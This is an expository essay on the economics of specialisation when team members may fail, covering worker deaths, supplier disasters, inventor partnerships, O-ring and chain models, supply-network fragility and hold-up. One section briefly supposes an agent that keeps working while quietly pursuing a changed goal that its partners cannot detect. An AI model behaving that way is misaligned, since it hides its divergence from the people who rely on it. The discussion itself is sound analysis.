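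The same raises are some evidence of whether the roles were complementary. A colleague who does the same job becomes more valuable after a death, because they can cover some of the missing work. A colleague whose own work depends on the vacant role becomes less useful until somebody fills it, as the Q-maker does in the example. In the first year, earnings rose by €224 for colleagues in the same broad group of occupations and by about a third less for those in other groups. On average, then, firms did not treat workers in other jobs as if they had become much less valuable.

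Some deaths may instead have lowered colleagues' pay. After a manager died, the estimated change in pay for colleagues in other occupations was negative, but the estimates are imprecise. The abstract of an earlier version, by Jäger and Heining, reported more firmly that such colleagues had lower wages after a high-skilled or specialised worker died.

The link with specialised skills is weak in the 2024 version. Among colleagues in the same occupation group, earnings rose by €187 where relatively few people in the area did the dead worker's job and by €122 where many did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jäger and colleagues also found no strong evidence that a scarcity of similar workers mattered more in specialised occupations. They measured specialisation by the rate at which pay in an occupation rises with experience, which may be a poor guide to whether a particular firm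 could do without a particular person.

A bigger difficulty is that Jäger and colleagues had no suitable data on revenue or productivity, and without such data nobody can calculate a single-failure loss. A firm of 14 that lost one worker may have lost more than a fourteenth of its output, or hardly anything. They cite an earlier finding by Isen that revenue falls by more than labour costs after a death, which at least suggests that firms lose something.

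They also followed only establishments that kept the same identification number throughout. A workshop that closed because it lost the one person it could not replace would therefore be missing from the results, although this is the kind of collapse that the fragility argument predicts. The evidence shows that surviving small firms usually fill a vacancy within about two years, at a considerable cost, but it can't rule out that a few firms fail outright.

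### When a missing part holds up the rest

Suppliers are closer to the P-maker and the Q-maker, because each delivers a part that a customer puts into its own product. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied what happened to customers when one of 41 major disasters struck a supplier in the United States. The disasters occurred between 1980 and 2013 and included hurricanes, floods, blizzards and earthquakes. Each lasted less than 30 days and did more than a billion dollars of damage.

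Barrot and Sauvagnat identified who supplied whom from sales disclosures, because companies listed on the American stock market must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. They compared the sales growth of customers whose supplier had its headquarters in a county hit by a disaster with that of other firms. They excluded supplier-customer pairs with headquarters within 300 miles of each other, since the same disaster might have hit both companies.

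The suppliers' sales growth fell by about three to five percentage points for three quarters. Their customers' growth fell by two to three points, with the largest fall in the third and fourth quarters after the disaster. Customers first using up parts they already had would explain this delay. Their growth did not later rise above its normal rate, so they seem to have lost these sales for good. Customers' growth also did not fall comparably when a disaster struck a company that had supplied them only at some other time, so it is unlikely that the disasters had simply reduced demand for the customers' products.

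These are large effects for such small suppliers. On average, a supplier's deliveries made up about 2.5% of the customer's cost of goods sold. If the customer could easily do without the part, a 4% shortfall would affect only about 0.1% of those costs. If every product needed the part and nobody else made it, the same shortfall would reduce output by 4%. The fall of about two percentage points is twenty times the first figure and half the second.

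Barrot and Sauvagnat made a more careful comparison, using a model of a whole network of firms that each choose labour and inputs to maximise profit. In the model, customers lose the most when the elasticity of substitution between suppliers' parts is close to zero (the first row of the elasticity table). Even then, they lose only 0.3% of their sales for each 1% that the supplier loses, compared with an estimate of about 0.5% for real firms. Treating parts as perfect complements therefore doesn't seem to exaggerate the damage over a few quarters.

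When a disaster struck one supplier, sales growth fell by 3.8 points at the same customer's other suppliers, even though no disaster had hit them. If the parts were good substitutes, the customer would have bought more from these suppliers. They were in the position of the Q-maker, who can go on making Q although nobody can combine it with P. For each dollar of sales lost by the suppliers that were hit, their customers lost $2.40, since a missing part can hold up a product worth far more than the part.

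### Parts that are hard to buy elsewhere

If the second premise matters, customers should suffer most when few other companies can make the missing part. Barrot and Sauvagnat called a supplier of such a part "specific" and used three measures to identify one: whether its industry makes differentiated goods instead of goods that trade at a standard price, its research and development spending relative to its sales, and how many patents it has. The table gives the fall in the customers' sales growth, in percentage points.

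| Measure of specificity | Disaster struck a specific supplier | Disaster struck another supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiated goods | 4.3 to 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Research and development | 3.2 to 3.9 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Patents | 3.4 to 3.9 | 1.6 to 2.0 |

By the first measure, almost all of the loss came from specific suppliers. The difference was smaller by the other two measures, perhaps because a company with few patents may still be the only one that makes a certain part. The disasters did not reduce specific suppliers' own sales more than those of other suppliers, so customers of specific suppliers probably lost more because those suppliers were harder to replace. A disaster at a specific supplier also had a larger effect on the customers' other suppliers, three to four times that of a disaster at a non-specific one.

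These pairs of companies may not be typical. A supplier that sells more than a tenth of its output to one customer may have designed its parts for that customer, which would make the losses unusually large. But Barrot and Sauvagnat got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a different source of information about suppliers, which was not limited to listed companies. A supplier's headquarters may also be far from its factory, but the average supplier had 60% of its employees in the same county as its headquarters, and errors in location would tend to hide an effect.

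Sales also depend on prices, so they do not measure output directly. A customer short of parts might raise its prices, and its sales would then fall by less than its output. Barrot and Sauvagnat found similar results for whole industries using an index of physical output, so prices are unlikely to explain the pattern.

Companies that buy from one another are not members of one team. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat wrote that they would expect similar results inside a firm if a shock struck the division that makes a specific part. That seems plausible, but they did not test it. A firm can move its own people between divisions more easily than a customer can send people to repair a supplier's factory. But an internal division is often the only source of its part, and a firm that planned never to buy the part elsewhere may have no other supplier.

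### Skills that only one partner can use

Sometimes a group loses its experience of working with one particular person, rather than a part or a trade that others know. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, measured the value of this experience to inventors. They combined American patent and tax records from 1996 to 2012 and found 4,714 inventors who had died aged 60 or younger. They matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared about 14,000 co-inventors of those who had died with a similar number of co-inventors of the living inventors.

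Eight years later, the surviving partners were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 less a year. Their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower. The gap had opened slowly and was still growing.

Some of the delay arises because an invention usually takes more than a year to become a patent application, and because inventors go on earning money from earlier joint projects after a partner dies. Jaravel and colleagues found that the loss appeared sooner in fields where patents come quickly. Finished and half-finished projects offset the loss for a while, as a stock of spare P would, so someone who looked only at the first year would greatly underestimate it.

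The loss was very specific to the partnership, and partners who had worked with the dead inventor most intensively lost the most. Inventors who had worked for the same employer but had never shared a patent with the dead inventor did not suffer in the same way, nor did those who had only a partner in common with the dead inventor. When Jaravel and colleagues left out patents that named the dead inventor, the difference between the two groups became much smaller. Most of what the survivors lost was joint work they could no longer do, although their other work suffered too.

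Two inventors might work well together because they happened to suit each other from the start, or because they learned to work together over several projects. Jaravel and colleagues' results fit the second explanation better. This would account for the slow recovery, because a survivor who finds an equally talented new partner still has to build up shared experience again. In the comparison group, too, new partners contributed to only about a quarter of inventors' patents in the years after the matched date.

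The records do not give the cause of death, and a long illness could have slowed a partnership before it ended. But the two groups had followed similar paths until the year of the death, and the results were much the same when inventors who had claimed tax deductions for high medical costs were excluded. Grief is harder to exclude because it would also be worst among close partners. However, grief would probably do most of its damage early, and the gap between the groups was still widening eight years after the death.

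Unlike the single-failure loss in the two-agent example, the 15% figure measures what one survivor produces after years of adjustment, including work on entirely different projects. The loss on the project that the death interrupted can be much greater. If two inventors are halfway through a design that only one of them fully understands, the project may lose everything when that person dies, while the other's career suffers only a modest setback.

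The German firms had restored their number of workers within about two years, whereas the American inventors still had not recovered after eight. The two studies measured different things in different kinds of work, so the contrast may overstate the difference. Still, it is what one would expect if replacing someone takes longer the more their skills are specific to one partnership. A firm that loses a bookkeeper can hire another, but an inventor who loses a partner of ten years cannot hire someone with the same shared experience. The new partner may be able to do all the tasks on the first day and still need several projects before the two work together as well as the old pair did.

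## How far to specialise when any agent may fail

A group takes a greater risk in creating a specialised role if the role would be hard to fill after an agent fails. Whether the role is still worth creating depends on how often agents fail and how much the group gains from it when none fail.

### A threshold for two agents

Suppose that in the two-agent example exactly one agent stops at the start of the day with probability p, and otherwise both work as planned. Nobody can fill the vacant role. The specialists make 46 products on a normal day and none on a day with a stop, so they average 46(1 − p). Independent agents with one long batch of each part average 44(1 − p) + 22p. Specialising gives the higher average if

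46(1 − p) > 44(1 − p) + 22p.

This simplifies to 24p < 2, so p must be below 1/12, or about 8.3%. If practice cuts the specialists' time per part to four minutes, they make 57 products on a normal day, and the threshold rises to 13/35, or about 37%.

If specialising increases output by G products on a normal day and reduces it by L on a day with a stop, it raises average output when p, the probability of a stop on a given day, is below G/(G + L).

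| Conditions | G | L | Specialise if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 2 | 22 | 8% |
| Specialists and independent agents both take four minutes a part | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| The stop comes at a random minute of the day | 2 | 5.2 | 28% |
| Only the specialists take four minutes a part | 13 | 22 | 37% |
| A set-up takes an hour | 12 | 12 | 50% |

When one agent fails, the specialists lose their whole output in every row except the one with a random stopping time, yet the threshold ranges from 8% to 50%. A group therefore can't decide whether to specialise from that loss alone. The 37% threshold may also be temporary, because it drops to 10% once the independent agents have practised enough to work as fast as the specialists.

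The comparison also depends on which independent plan the specialists are measured against. They do better than agents who make one product at a time whenever p is below 79%. A group that relied on this figure would accept far too much risk, because it could get most of the gain by having independent agents work in longer batches.

If each agent instead fails independently with probability p, both can be absent on the same day. The specialists then average 46(1 − p)² and the independent agents 44(1 − p), so specialising produces more on average only if p is below 1/23, or 4.3%. That is about half the earlier threshold, because either agent can now fail.

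### The best size of team

With more agents, the question becomes how many should depend on one another. A simple answer follows from two standard assumptions. The first, as in Becker and Murphy's model, is that planned output per head is proportional to n^θ, where n is team size and θ measures the gain from specialising. The second is that the team produces nothing unless all n members perform, and each fails independently with probability p.

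If a lone worker's planned output is 1, expected output per head is

n^θ × (1 − p)^n.

One more member raises planned output per head by a proportion of roughly θ/n and lowers the chance of finishing by a proportion of about p. The first effect shrinks as the team grows and the second doesn't, so the team should grow until they are equal, at about n = θ/p. The exact answer comes from setting the derivative of the logarithm, θ/n + ln(1 − p), to zero:

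n* = −θ / ln(1 − p).

With θ = 0.5, the best team has about 10 members if each fails 5% of the time, and about 50 if each fails 1% of the time. The table shows how output depends on team size when p is 5%.

| Team size | Planned output per head | Chance that all perform | Expected output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 90% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 77% | 1.73 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 60% | 1.89 |
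| 20 | 4.47 | 36% | 1.60 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 8% | 0.54 |

At the best team size, the chance that every agent performs is (1 − p)^n* = e^(−θ), which is 61% when θ is 0.5 and doesn't depend on p. If each agent becomes one-fifth as likely to fail, the planner makes the team five times as large to specialise further. Output per head more than doubles, but the team fails as often as before.

*Production Chains* (Levine, 2010) derives this result in a slightly more general model. Each person in a chain of k people supplies the next, and the chain produces nothing if any one of them falls ill, goes bankrupt or has a machine break down. Failures can cluster: with probability r, a person belongs to a chain in which everybody fails. In the other chains, people fail independently, at a rate that keeps each person's overall chance of failing at p. The best length is then θ / (ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p)), which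 is the formula above when r is zero.

Longer chains are worthwhile when failures cluster, because a second failure in a chain that has already stopped does no further harm. If p is 5% and r is 2%, the best chain has 16 people instead of 10. The 16-person chain finishes with probability (1 − r)e^(−θ), or 59%.

The result also depends on how the gain from specialising grows. If every extra specialist multiplied planned output by the same factor λ, each would multiply expected output by λ(1 − p). The best chain would then be infinitely long if λ(1 − p) were above 1, and a single person if it were below 1. Levine rejected the infinite chain as unrealistic because it would almost never produce anything, but would produce a gigantic amount when it did. He thought inventing drugs and making films came closest to this. Planned output that grows as n^θ avoids both extremes because each new member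 raises it by a smaller proportion than the last.

### When agents become less reliable

A team that chose its size when failures were rare may lose much of its output if they become more common. Suppose teams of 50 formed when p was 1%, and p then rises to 2%. The chance of finishing falls from 61% to 36%, which cuts expected output by 40%. A team of ten that formed when p was 5% loses only 10% if p rises to 6%. When p is 2%, teams of 50 produce about as much per head as teams of ten would, and teams of 25 would produce 17% more than either. But the teams of 50 can't quickly shrink to 25, because people who have trained for one role in fifty can't quickly learn a broader one.

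Levine concluded from this that rich economies, which have longer chains, should have higher unemployment and more crises, and that this may be worth accepting. His evidence was weak. He listed eight countries with very low unemployment and described them as poor, although one of them, Bermuda, is rich. The countries with the highest unemployment, Zimbabwe and Liberia, were also very poor, and he attributed their rates to political breakdown. In the published version, Levine (2012) claimed only that advanced economies "may" use their resources less fully.

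### Accepting failure on four days in ten

A risk-neutral planner cares only about average output. At a failure rate of 5%, a team of ten makes 31.6 units on 60% of days and nothing on the other 40%, which averages 18.9 units a day. Ten people working alone average 9.5. Over a few hundred days, the team will almost certainly have made about twice as much. A planner who can wait that long, and can store output or borrow against it, has no reason to mind the days without output.

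Ten people working alone are the better choice for someone who has to deliver eight units tonight, because they make at least eight on 99% of days, whereas the team fails on two days in five. To a risk-averse planner, an extra unit is worth less when they already have plenty, so the 31.6 units the team makes on a good day don't make up for having nothing on a bad one.

Suppose the planner values y units at y^(1 − ρ), where ρ is between 0 and 1 and a higher ρ means more aversion to risk. Expected value is then n^(θ(1 − ρ)) × (1 − p)^n, so the best team has (1 − ρ) times as many members as before. With ρ = 0.5, it has about five members instead of ten.

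Even someone only slightly worried about risk has good reason to prefer the smaller team. Going from ten members to five raises the chance of finishing from 60% to 77% and lowers average output by less than 9%. As with Becker and Murphy's coordination costs, expected output changes slowly near its maximum, but the chance of finishing changes quickly. A group that seeks only the highest average output may therefore take on a lot of risk for very little extra output.

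### One team of a hundred or ten teams of ten

A planner with many agents can also reduce risk by dividing them into teams that don't need one another. The table compares several ways to organise 100 agents, again with θ = 0.5.

| Arrangement | Planned output | Share lost if one agent fails | Average output, p = 5% | Average output, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team of 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 6 | 366 |
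| Two teams of 50 | 707 | 50% | 54 | 428 |
| Ten teams of ten | 316 | 10% | 189 | 286 |
| Twenty teams of five | 224 | 5% | 173 | 213 |
| 100 agents working alone | 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 |

One failure loses all 1,000 planned units when there is a single team, but only 31.6 units when there are ten, because the other nine carry on. At a failure rate of 5%, all ten teams fail on the same day only about once in 9,000 days, and at least three finish on nearly 99% of days.

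This protection sacrifices a lot of output if the agents rarely fail. With no failures, ten teams of ten would make less than a third of what one team of 100 would, because each member has to cover ten times as many tasks. At a failure rate of 1%, the ten teams average a third less than two teams of 50. This loss disappears if the job has only ten tasks worth separating, since a group of 100 would then have ten people in each role anyway.

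If the members of different teams share what they make, each person's income also becomes much steadier. In Levine's model, giving everyone the same income means that successful teams must hand over a share of their output equal to the share of teams that fail. That share is 39% at the risk-neutral optimum with θ = 0.5, so full insurance is impossible there if people can keep back more than 61% of what they produce. Levine showed that for people with moderate risk aversion, better insurance leads to longer chains and more frequent failure, because a failed chain then hurts its members less.

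Even with ten separate teams, when one tyre-maker fails, the other nine people in that team are idle, although another team may need one of them. Levine illustrated this with three chains making Jaguars, BMWs and Toyotas, each with one person for tyres, one for pistons and one for everything else. Suppose three people fail. If all three worked on the Jaguar, the other two chains still produce cars. If each chain loses a person in a different role, no chain is complete, but the remaining six people can form two complete chains if they can work on one another's cars. If all three tyre-makers fail, nobody can make a car, however the others regroup.

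With ten teams of ten and a failure rate of 5%, an average of 6.0 teams have all their members present. If the teams can regroup, with members replacing absent people in the same role on other teams, the number of complete teams is the number of people present in the scarcest role, which averages 8.3. This assumes that regrouping is quick and that parts made for one team fit another's product. It also assumes that failures are unrelated, since a common cause that strikes everybody in one role stops all ten teams, as with the tyre-makers.

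### When the gain from specialising has a limit

A planner who always accepts a 39% chance of failure seems reckless when agents hardly ever fail. The planner does so because the gain from specialising, n^θ, has no upper limit, so specialising further always adds to it. *On the Origins of Comparative Advantage* (Costinot, 2009) uses a model in which the gain is limited, because specialising only saves the time that workers spend learning.

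Costinot's example is an island where each worker has 300 days. It takes one day to learn any task and another to perform it. A pin requires 10 tasks and a computer 100. Workers sign contracts to perform their tasks, but only 90% of workers honour them, and the rest do nothing. For the rest of the team, a broken contract has the same effect as an agent that stops working.

A worker who makes whole pins alone spends 10 days learning and has 290 left, so the expected number of productive days is 0.9 × 290 = 261. In a pair, each worker learns only five tasks and has 295 days left, but both succeed only 81% of the time, which gives 239 days, so pin-makers should work alone. A lone computer-maker gets 0.9 × 200 = 180 productive days, while each member of a pair gets 0.81 × 250 = 202.5, so computer-makers should work in pairs. The choices differ because specialising saves ten times as much learning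 time in computers, while the risk is the same in both industries. If only half the workers keep their contracts, a lone computer-maker gets 100 days and each member of a pair gets 62.5, so computer-makers should work alone too.

For a team of N, if each worker has h days and the product needs z tasks, each member learns z/N tasks and the expected number of productive days per worker is

(1 − p)^N × (h − z/N).

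Setting the derivative to zero gives hN² − zN + z/ln(1 − p) = 0, whose positive solution is the best team size. This size grows with the number of tasks and shrinks as the chance of failure increases. Nobody can have more than h productive days, however many people join.

The next table compares the two kinds of gain. It uses Costinot's figures for computers but allows teams of any size.

| Chance that each agent fails | Best team, no limit to the gain (θ = 0.5) | Chance that it finishes | Best team, computers | Chance that it finishes |
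|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 59% | 2 | 81% |
| 5% | 10 | 60% | 3 | 86% |
| 1% | 50 | 61% | 6 | 94% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 61% | 18 | 98% |

When the only gain from specialising is that each member has less to learn, the best team size grows roughly with 1/√p instead of 1/p, and the team becomes more reliable as its members do. The constant 61% therefore comes from the assumed shape of the gain and is not a general feature of specialised production. A group should check whether its members would keep improving as their roles narrow, or would soon have no more learning to save.

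Greater general knowledge also has opposite effects in the two models, leading to larger teams in Becker and Murphy's and smaller ones in Costinot's. If education makes the island's 300 days worth 600, a lone computer-maker gets 450 productive days and each member of a pair 445.5. Working alone is now better because learning takes up a smaller share of the worker's time and a broken contract wastes more.

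Costinot did not test these predictions about team size directly. He measured an industry's complexity by how long its workers said it took to become fully trained, from about two months in knitting mills to almost three years in optical and health supplies. He then used export and education data to infer which countries had the best institutions. That inference assumes the model is correct, so the ranking can't confirm the model.

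### Backup suppliers and sudden collapse

The teams in Levine's and Costinot's models have no backups. In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022), every firm has several possible suppliers for each part it needs, but the network can still collapse.

Each firm in their model needs m different parts and has k possible suppliers for each. A relationship with a supplier works with probability x, which Elliott and colleagues call its strength. It can fail because of a late delivery or a misunderstanding about an order. A firm can produce only if, for every part, it has at least one working relationship with a supplier that can itself produce. The suppliers face the same condition, and so on back to firms that need no specially made parts.

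If a proportion r of suppliers can produce, the chance that a particular supplier both can produce and delivers is xr. The chance that at least one of k does so is 1 − (1 − xr)^k, and a firm needs this for all m parts. The proportion of their customers that can produce is therefore

(1 − (1 − xr)^k)^m.

Starting with r = 1 and applying the formula once for each layer of suppliers gives the proportion of firms that can produce. The results below are for two parts, each with two possible suppliers.

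| Strength of each relationship | 5 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 75% | 47% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

If the strength falls from 90% to 85%, a deep network loses about a tenth of its output. If it falls further to 80%, the network loses all of it. The exact threshold is the lowest strength x at which some positive share r of firms able to produce stays the same from one layer to the next. With m = k = 2 and u = xr, this requires 1 = x × u × (2 − u)². The maximum of u(2 − u)² is 32/27, at u = 2/3, so x must be at least 27/32, or 84.4%. At that strength, 79% of firms can still produce. Just below it, the share falls towards zero as the number of layers grows.

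One failure makes others more likely because each firm needs more than one part. When few suppliers can produce, halving their number roughly halves a firm's chance of getting each part. If the firm needs two parts, its chance of getting both falls to about a quarter of what it was. Its own customers then face a worse shortage than it did.

The jump is a true discontinuity only in an infinitely deep network. With ten layers, a fall in strength from 85% to 84% reduces the proportion of working firms only from 87% to 83%. But a fall to 80% is still very damaging with ten layers, and real networks can be that deep. Elliott and Golub (2022), in *Networks and Economic Fragility*, report that Toyota has traced its suppliers through ten levels and identified 400,000 items that it buys directly or indirectly.

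A planner choosing the strength of every relationship would never leave the network at the threshold, because a tiny improvement near it would raise output enormously at modest cost. Firms that choose for themselves may stop there. A firm that strengthens its relationships becomes a more dependable supplier, but its customers don't pay for that benefit. A firm whose suppliers are already dependable also has less reason to invest, because it needs only one working source for each part. Elliott and colleagues proved that, for products with at least three parts, these incentives leave firms at the threshold across a range of costs and profits. Their numerical results suggest the same for products with two parts.

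In such a network the single-failure loss is close to zero, because with so many firms no single one matters to total output. Yet a slight weakening of every relationship, perhaps because banks lend a little less or courts take longer to enforce contracts, can stop nearly all production. A group that tests its resilience by removing one agent at a time would miss this danger.

Direct evidence for the threshold is scarce. An earlier version of the paper, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), describes how two strikes at General Motors parts plants in 1998 shut down 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants, which reduced the company's earnings by $2.83 billion. The strikes show that missing parts can stop production far away, but the disruption began with large local stoppages rather than a slight weakening everywhere. Elliott and Golub describe the theory of fragile networks as still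 at a formative stage.

### When one failure does not waste everyone's work

These models limit team size because they assume that one agent's failure wastes the work of everyone else on the team. If the team lost only the failed agent's share, expected output per head would be n^θ × (1 − p). This rises with n, so the best team would include every agent, however often agents failed.

Costinot points out that dividing the work puts output at risk in his model because every task is essential and a task performed for one unit of the product can't be used for another. If either condition were dropped, expected output would depend on the chance that one worker performs, whatever the size of the team, and each worker would specialise in a single task. Costinot's results still hold if workers can partly make up for a missing task, as long as the elasticity of substitution is below 1, because every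 task then remains essential. Without the second condition, the regrouped teams finish 83% of their planned output instead of 60%, and with many more teams the figure would approach 95%.

Production collapses suddenly only if firms also depend on particular suppliers for more than one part. Elliott and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, considered firms that can approach any supplier able to produce. With two parts and two attempts to get each, 96% of firms succeed when 85% of attempts work, and 92% succeed when 80% do, so there is no sudden drop. If firms depend on particular suppliers for only one part, with two possible sources, production in a deep network still stops when strength falls to 50%, but it declines gradually. A third of firms can produce at a strength of 55%, and 8% at 51%.

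Many real failures destroy more than one agent's share of the output but not all of it. If each failure halves the team's remaining output, the best team size is −θ/ln(1 − p/2). When θ is 0.5 and p is 5%, that is about 20 members, compared with ten when any failure destroys everything. The team of 20 still delivers only about 60% of its planned output on average. But it delivers at least half on 74% of days, while the all-or-nothing team of ten delivers nothing on 40% of them.

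## When an agent keeps working but behaves differently

An agent can stay at work but do its job badly, demand a larger share of the proceeds, or start to pursue something other than finished products. Most of the models of team size leave out these cases and treat an agent as either doing its job or contributing nothing.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | When the others notice | Who bears the loss |
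|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Almost at once, if each part goes straight to the next agent | Everyone who shares the output |
| Its work gets worse | When a part fails, which may be after the sale | The other agents and the customers, and the agent itself if someone traces the fault |
| It bargains for more | At once, because the others have to hear the demand | Whoever pays, or everyone if the talks fail |
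| It pursues another goal | Perhaps only when the old and new goals require different actions | Those who still have the old goal |

If the P-maker in the two-agent example stops, the Q-maker notices within minutes because no more P arrive. If half the P are faulty, P still arrive at the usual pace, and the first sign of trouble may be a customer complaint. If the P-maker demands more money and the Q-maker gives in, the pair still makes the same 46 products but divides the proceeds differently.

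A change of goal can be harder to notice than any of these, because the agent may go on doing the same work for a different reason. Suppose the Q-maker comes to want as many Q as possible, whether or not anyone uses them. On an ordinary day it makes 46 Q, as before, and nobody loses anything. On a day when each P takes ten minutes, the pair can make 30 products if the Q-maker stops early and helps with P. The changed Q-maker keeps making Q, and the pair finishes only 23. Even then, its partner can't be sure the goal has changed, because a Q-maker that had forgotten how to make P would act the same way.

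### When the qualities of all tasks multiply

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled products that a mistake in any one task can ruin. The name comes from the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. If a product needs n tasks, with one worker for each, expected output is

K^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B,

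where K is the amount of capital, α measures how much capital helps, and B is output per worker when every task goes perfectly and there is one unit of capital. The quality q of a worker is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after that worker has done the task. A quality of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone who always takes 5% off the value.

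Ten specialists, each with a quality of 0.99, together preserve 0.99^10, or 90.4%, of the full value. If one of them falls to 0.5, the team preserves 45.7%, so the value of its output drops by 49.5%. The other nine can't make up for this by working faster, because every product passes through the tenth agent.

If ten agents each do all ten tasks instead, their products also keep 90.4% of the full value when everyone works well. If one agent falls to 0.5 at every task, its own products become almost worthless, since 0.5^10 is about 0.1%, but the other nine agents' products are as good as before, so the group loses about 10%. If the agent falls to 0.5 at only one task, the group loses 5%.

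In this comparison, dividing the tasks changes how many products one agent's mistakes can affect, because a specialist works on every product and a generalist on a tenth of them. It does not make mistakes more likely. Kremer states that n is the number of things that can go wrong with a product, and that there is no reason to expect more mistakes when one worker puts on the bolt and another the nut. If all ten agents fall from 0.99 to 0.95, perhaps because they share a model that has got worse, output drops by 34% whether they specialise or not.

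A planner who knows which agents have got worse can limit the damage by putting them in the same team. Suppose two agents out of twenty fall to 0.5. If they are in separate teams of ten, both teams lose half their output. If they are in the same team, that team loses three-quarters of its output and the other loses none, and the two teams together produce 24% more than if each had one weak member. Competition has the same effect in Kremer's model, because firms whose other workers are good will pay the most for another good one.

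Poor work in some tasks also reduces the benefit of doing other tasks well. If quality halves in two tasks, say maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%, and so does the extra output from improving quality in any other task. Workers in those other tasks then have less reason to train, so the group's losses may grow over time.

In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones distinguishes O-ring jobs from "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers can do as much as one excellent worker. If ten agents' contributions add up instead of multiplying, one agent's fall from 0.99 to 0.5 reduces the group's output by only about 5%, even if each agent has a separate role.

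### Bad parts and missing parts

Suppose half of the P-maker's 46 parts are faulty, and nobody can tell until the product is in use. The pair makes 46 products, of which 23 work. If the P-maker had made only 23 parts, all good, the pair would still have had 23 working products, with 23 Q left over. With those in stock, the pair could make 56 products the next day instead of 46, provided the Q-maker can also make P. The undetected faults waste those 23 Q as well, because they are built into products that don't work.

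The waste grows with the number of agents who add work to a bad part. In a chain of ten specialists who each spend five minutes on a product, a mistake at the first stage wastes five minutes if somebody notices immediately, and 50 if nobody notices until the end. A mistake at the last stage always wastes 50. Kremer shows that the best workers should be at the end of the chain if workers catch mistakes before passing the product on. His example is Rembrandt, who painted the faces and hands after his assistants had prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure. If mistakes stay hidden, though, a careless worker at the first stage does as much damage as one at the last.

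The Q-maker could check every P on arrival. If each check takes a minute, the pair makes 38 products on a normal day instead of 46. Checking every P is therefore worthwhile only if faults are common, or if a faulty product does much more harm than the work it wastes, as a car with bad brakes can.

Whether anyone can tell who caused a bad product also matters. If pins have no points, an employer presumably knows whom to blame, but Rauh observes in *The O-ring theory of the firm* that after a bad meal a restaurant may not know whether the customer disliked the food or the service. Rauh combines O-ring production with Becker and Murphy's division of labour to model what an employer must pay people to make an effort. In the main example, agents value money at the square root of its amount, so they dislike uncertain pay.

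Suppose each of ten agents succeeds 95% of the time when it tries and never when it doesn't. If the bonus depends on an agent's own result, average pay must be 5% higher than if the employer could watch the agent work. If it depends on the team's result, average pay must be 67% higher, because the team succeeds only 60% of the time and an agent who tried may still get nothing. Rauh finds that the cost of motivating people limits the division of labour only when the employer can't observe individual results. Specialised roles are therefore cheaper to supervise when someone can test each role's output separately.

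### Bargaining over 46 products

Suppose a product sells for one coin, and the two specialists have to agree how to divide the 46 coins they earn in a day. A standard assumption is that each gets what it could earn without an agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds.

| Coins each could earn alone | P-maker's share | Q-maker's share |
|---|---|---|
| 22 each | 23 | 23 |
| Nothing for either | 23 | 23 |
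| P-maker 22, Q-maker nothing | 34 | 12 |

The agents get equal shares if both can still make the whole product or if neither can. But if only the P-maker has kept that ability, it takes almost three-quarters of the proceeds. A Q-maker that expects this won't specialise, because it would earn 12 coins instead of the 22 it can earn by working independently. The pair then gives up two products a day that they could have shared.

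Agents may also refuse to invest in a joint project. Suppose the Q-maker could spend seven coins on a fixture that fits only this partner's parts and raises the pair's output from 46 products to 57. The extra 11 products are worth 11 coins, so the pair would be better off with the fixture. But once it exists, the P-maker can bargain for half of the extra output, which leaves the Q-maker with 5.5 coins for the seven it spent. A Q-maker that foresees this hold-up will not build the fixture, even if neither agent behaves badly.

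The parties can try to agree on the shares beforehand, but it is difficult to write a contract that covers everything, as Grossman and Hart (1986) discuss in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, then discovers that a further print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a further run, the press's owner decides whether to print more and can charge for agreeing. Grossman and Hart call this power a residual right of control, and define ownership as having such rights. Buying the press would protect the publisher, but the printer would then have less reason to invest in the business. They conclude that the press should belong to whichever side's investment matters more.

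With more than two parties, the right to withhold something can do more damage. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, imagine a chef who can learn a style of cooking, at a cost of 100, that is worth 240 to one rich customer on a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must reach an agreement with both the skipper and the customer and can expect a third of the 240, or 80, so the chef doesn't learn. If the customer or the chef owns the yacht, the two can replace the skipper and split the 240 between them. The chef then gets 120, and does learn. The skipper's skills are easy to replace, so all his bargaining power comes from being able to keep the chef off the yacht.

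Hart and Moore also consider dividing the yacht, so that the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull. Neither part is useful without the other, so anyone who needs the yacht must deal with both owners. They conclude that highly complementary assets should have a single owner. By the same reasoning, letting every specialist in a group own an indispensable tool increases the number of agents who can hold up the rest by withholding their tools.

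### Contracts and the number of roles

Becker and Murphy included hold-up in their cost of coordination but did not model how it arises. *Contracts and the Division of Labor* (Acemoglu, Antràs and Helpman, 2005) models this. A firm chooses how many tasks to divide its production into and hires a different worker for each. A contract can specify some of what a worker does, and the worker decides the rest. After everyone has done their work, the firm and the workers bargain over the revenue. Each receives their Shapley value, the average amount they add to the group's revenue over all the orders in which the members could have joined.

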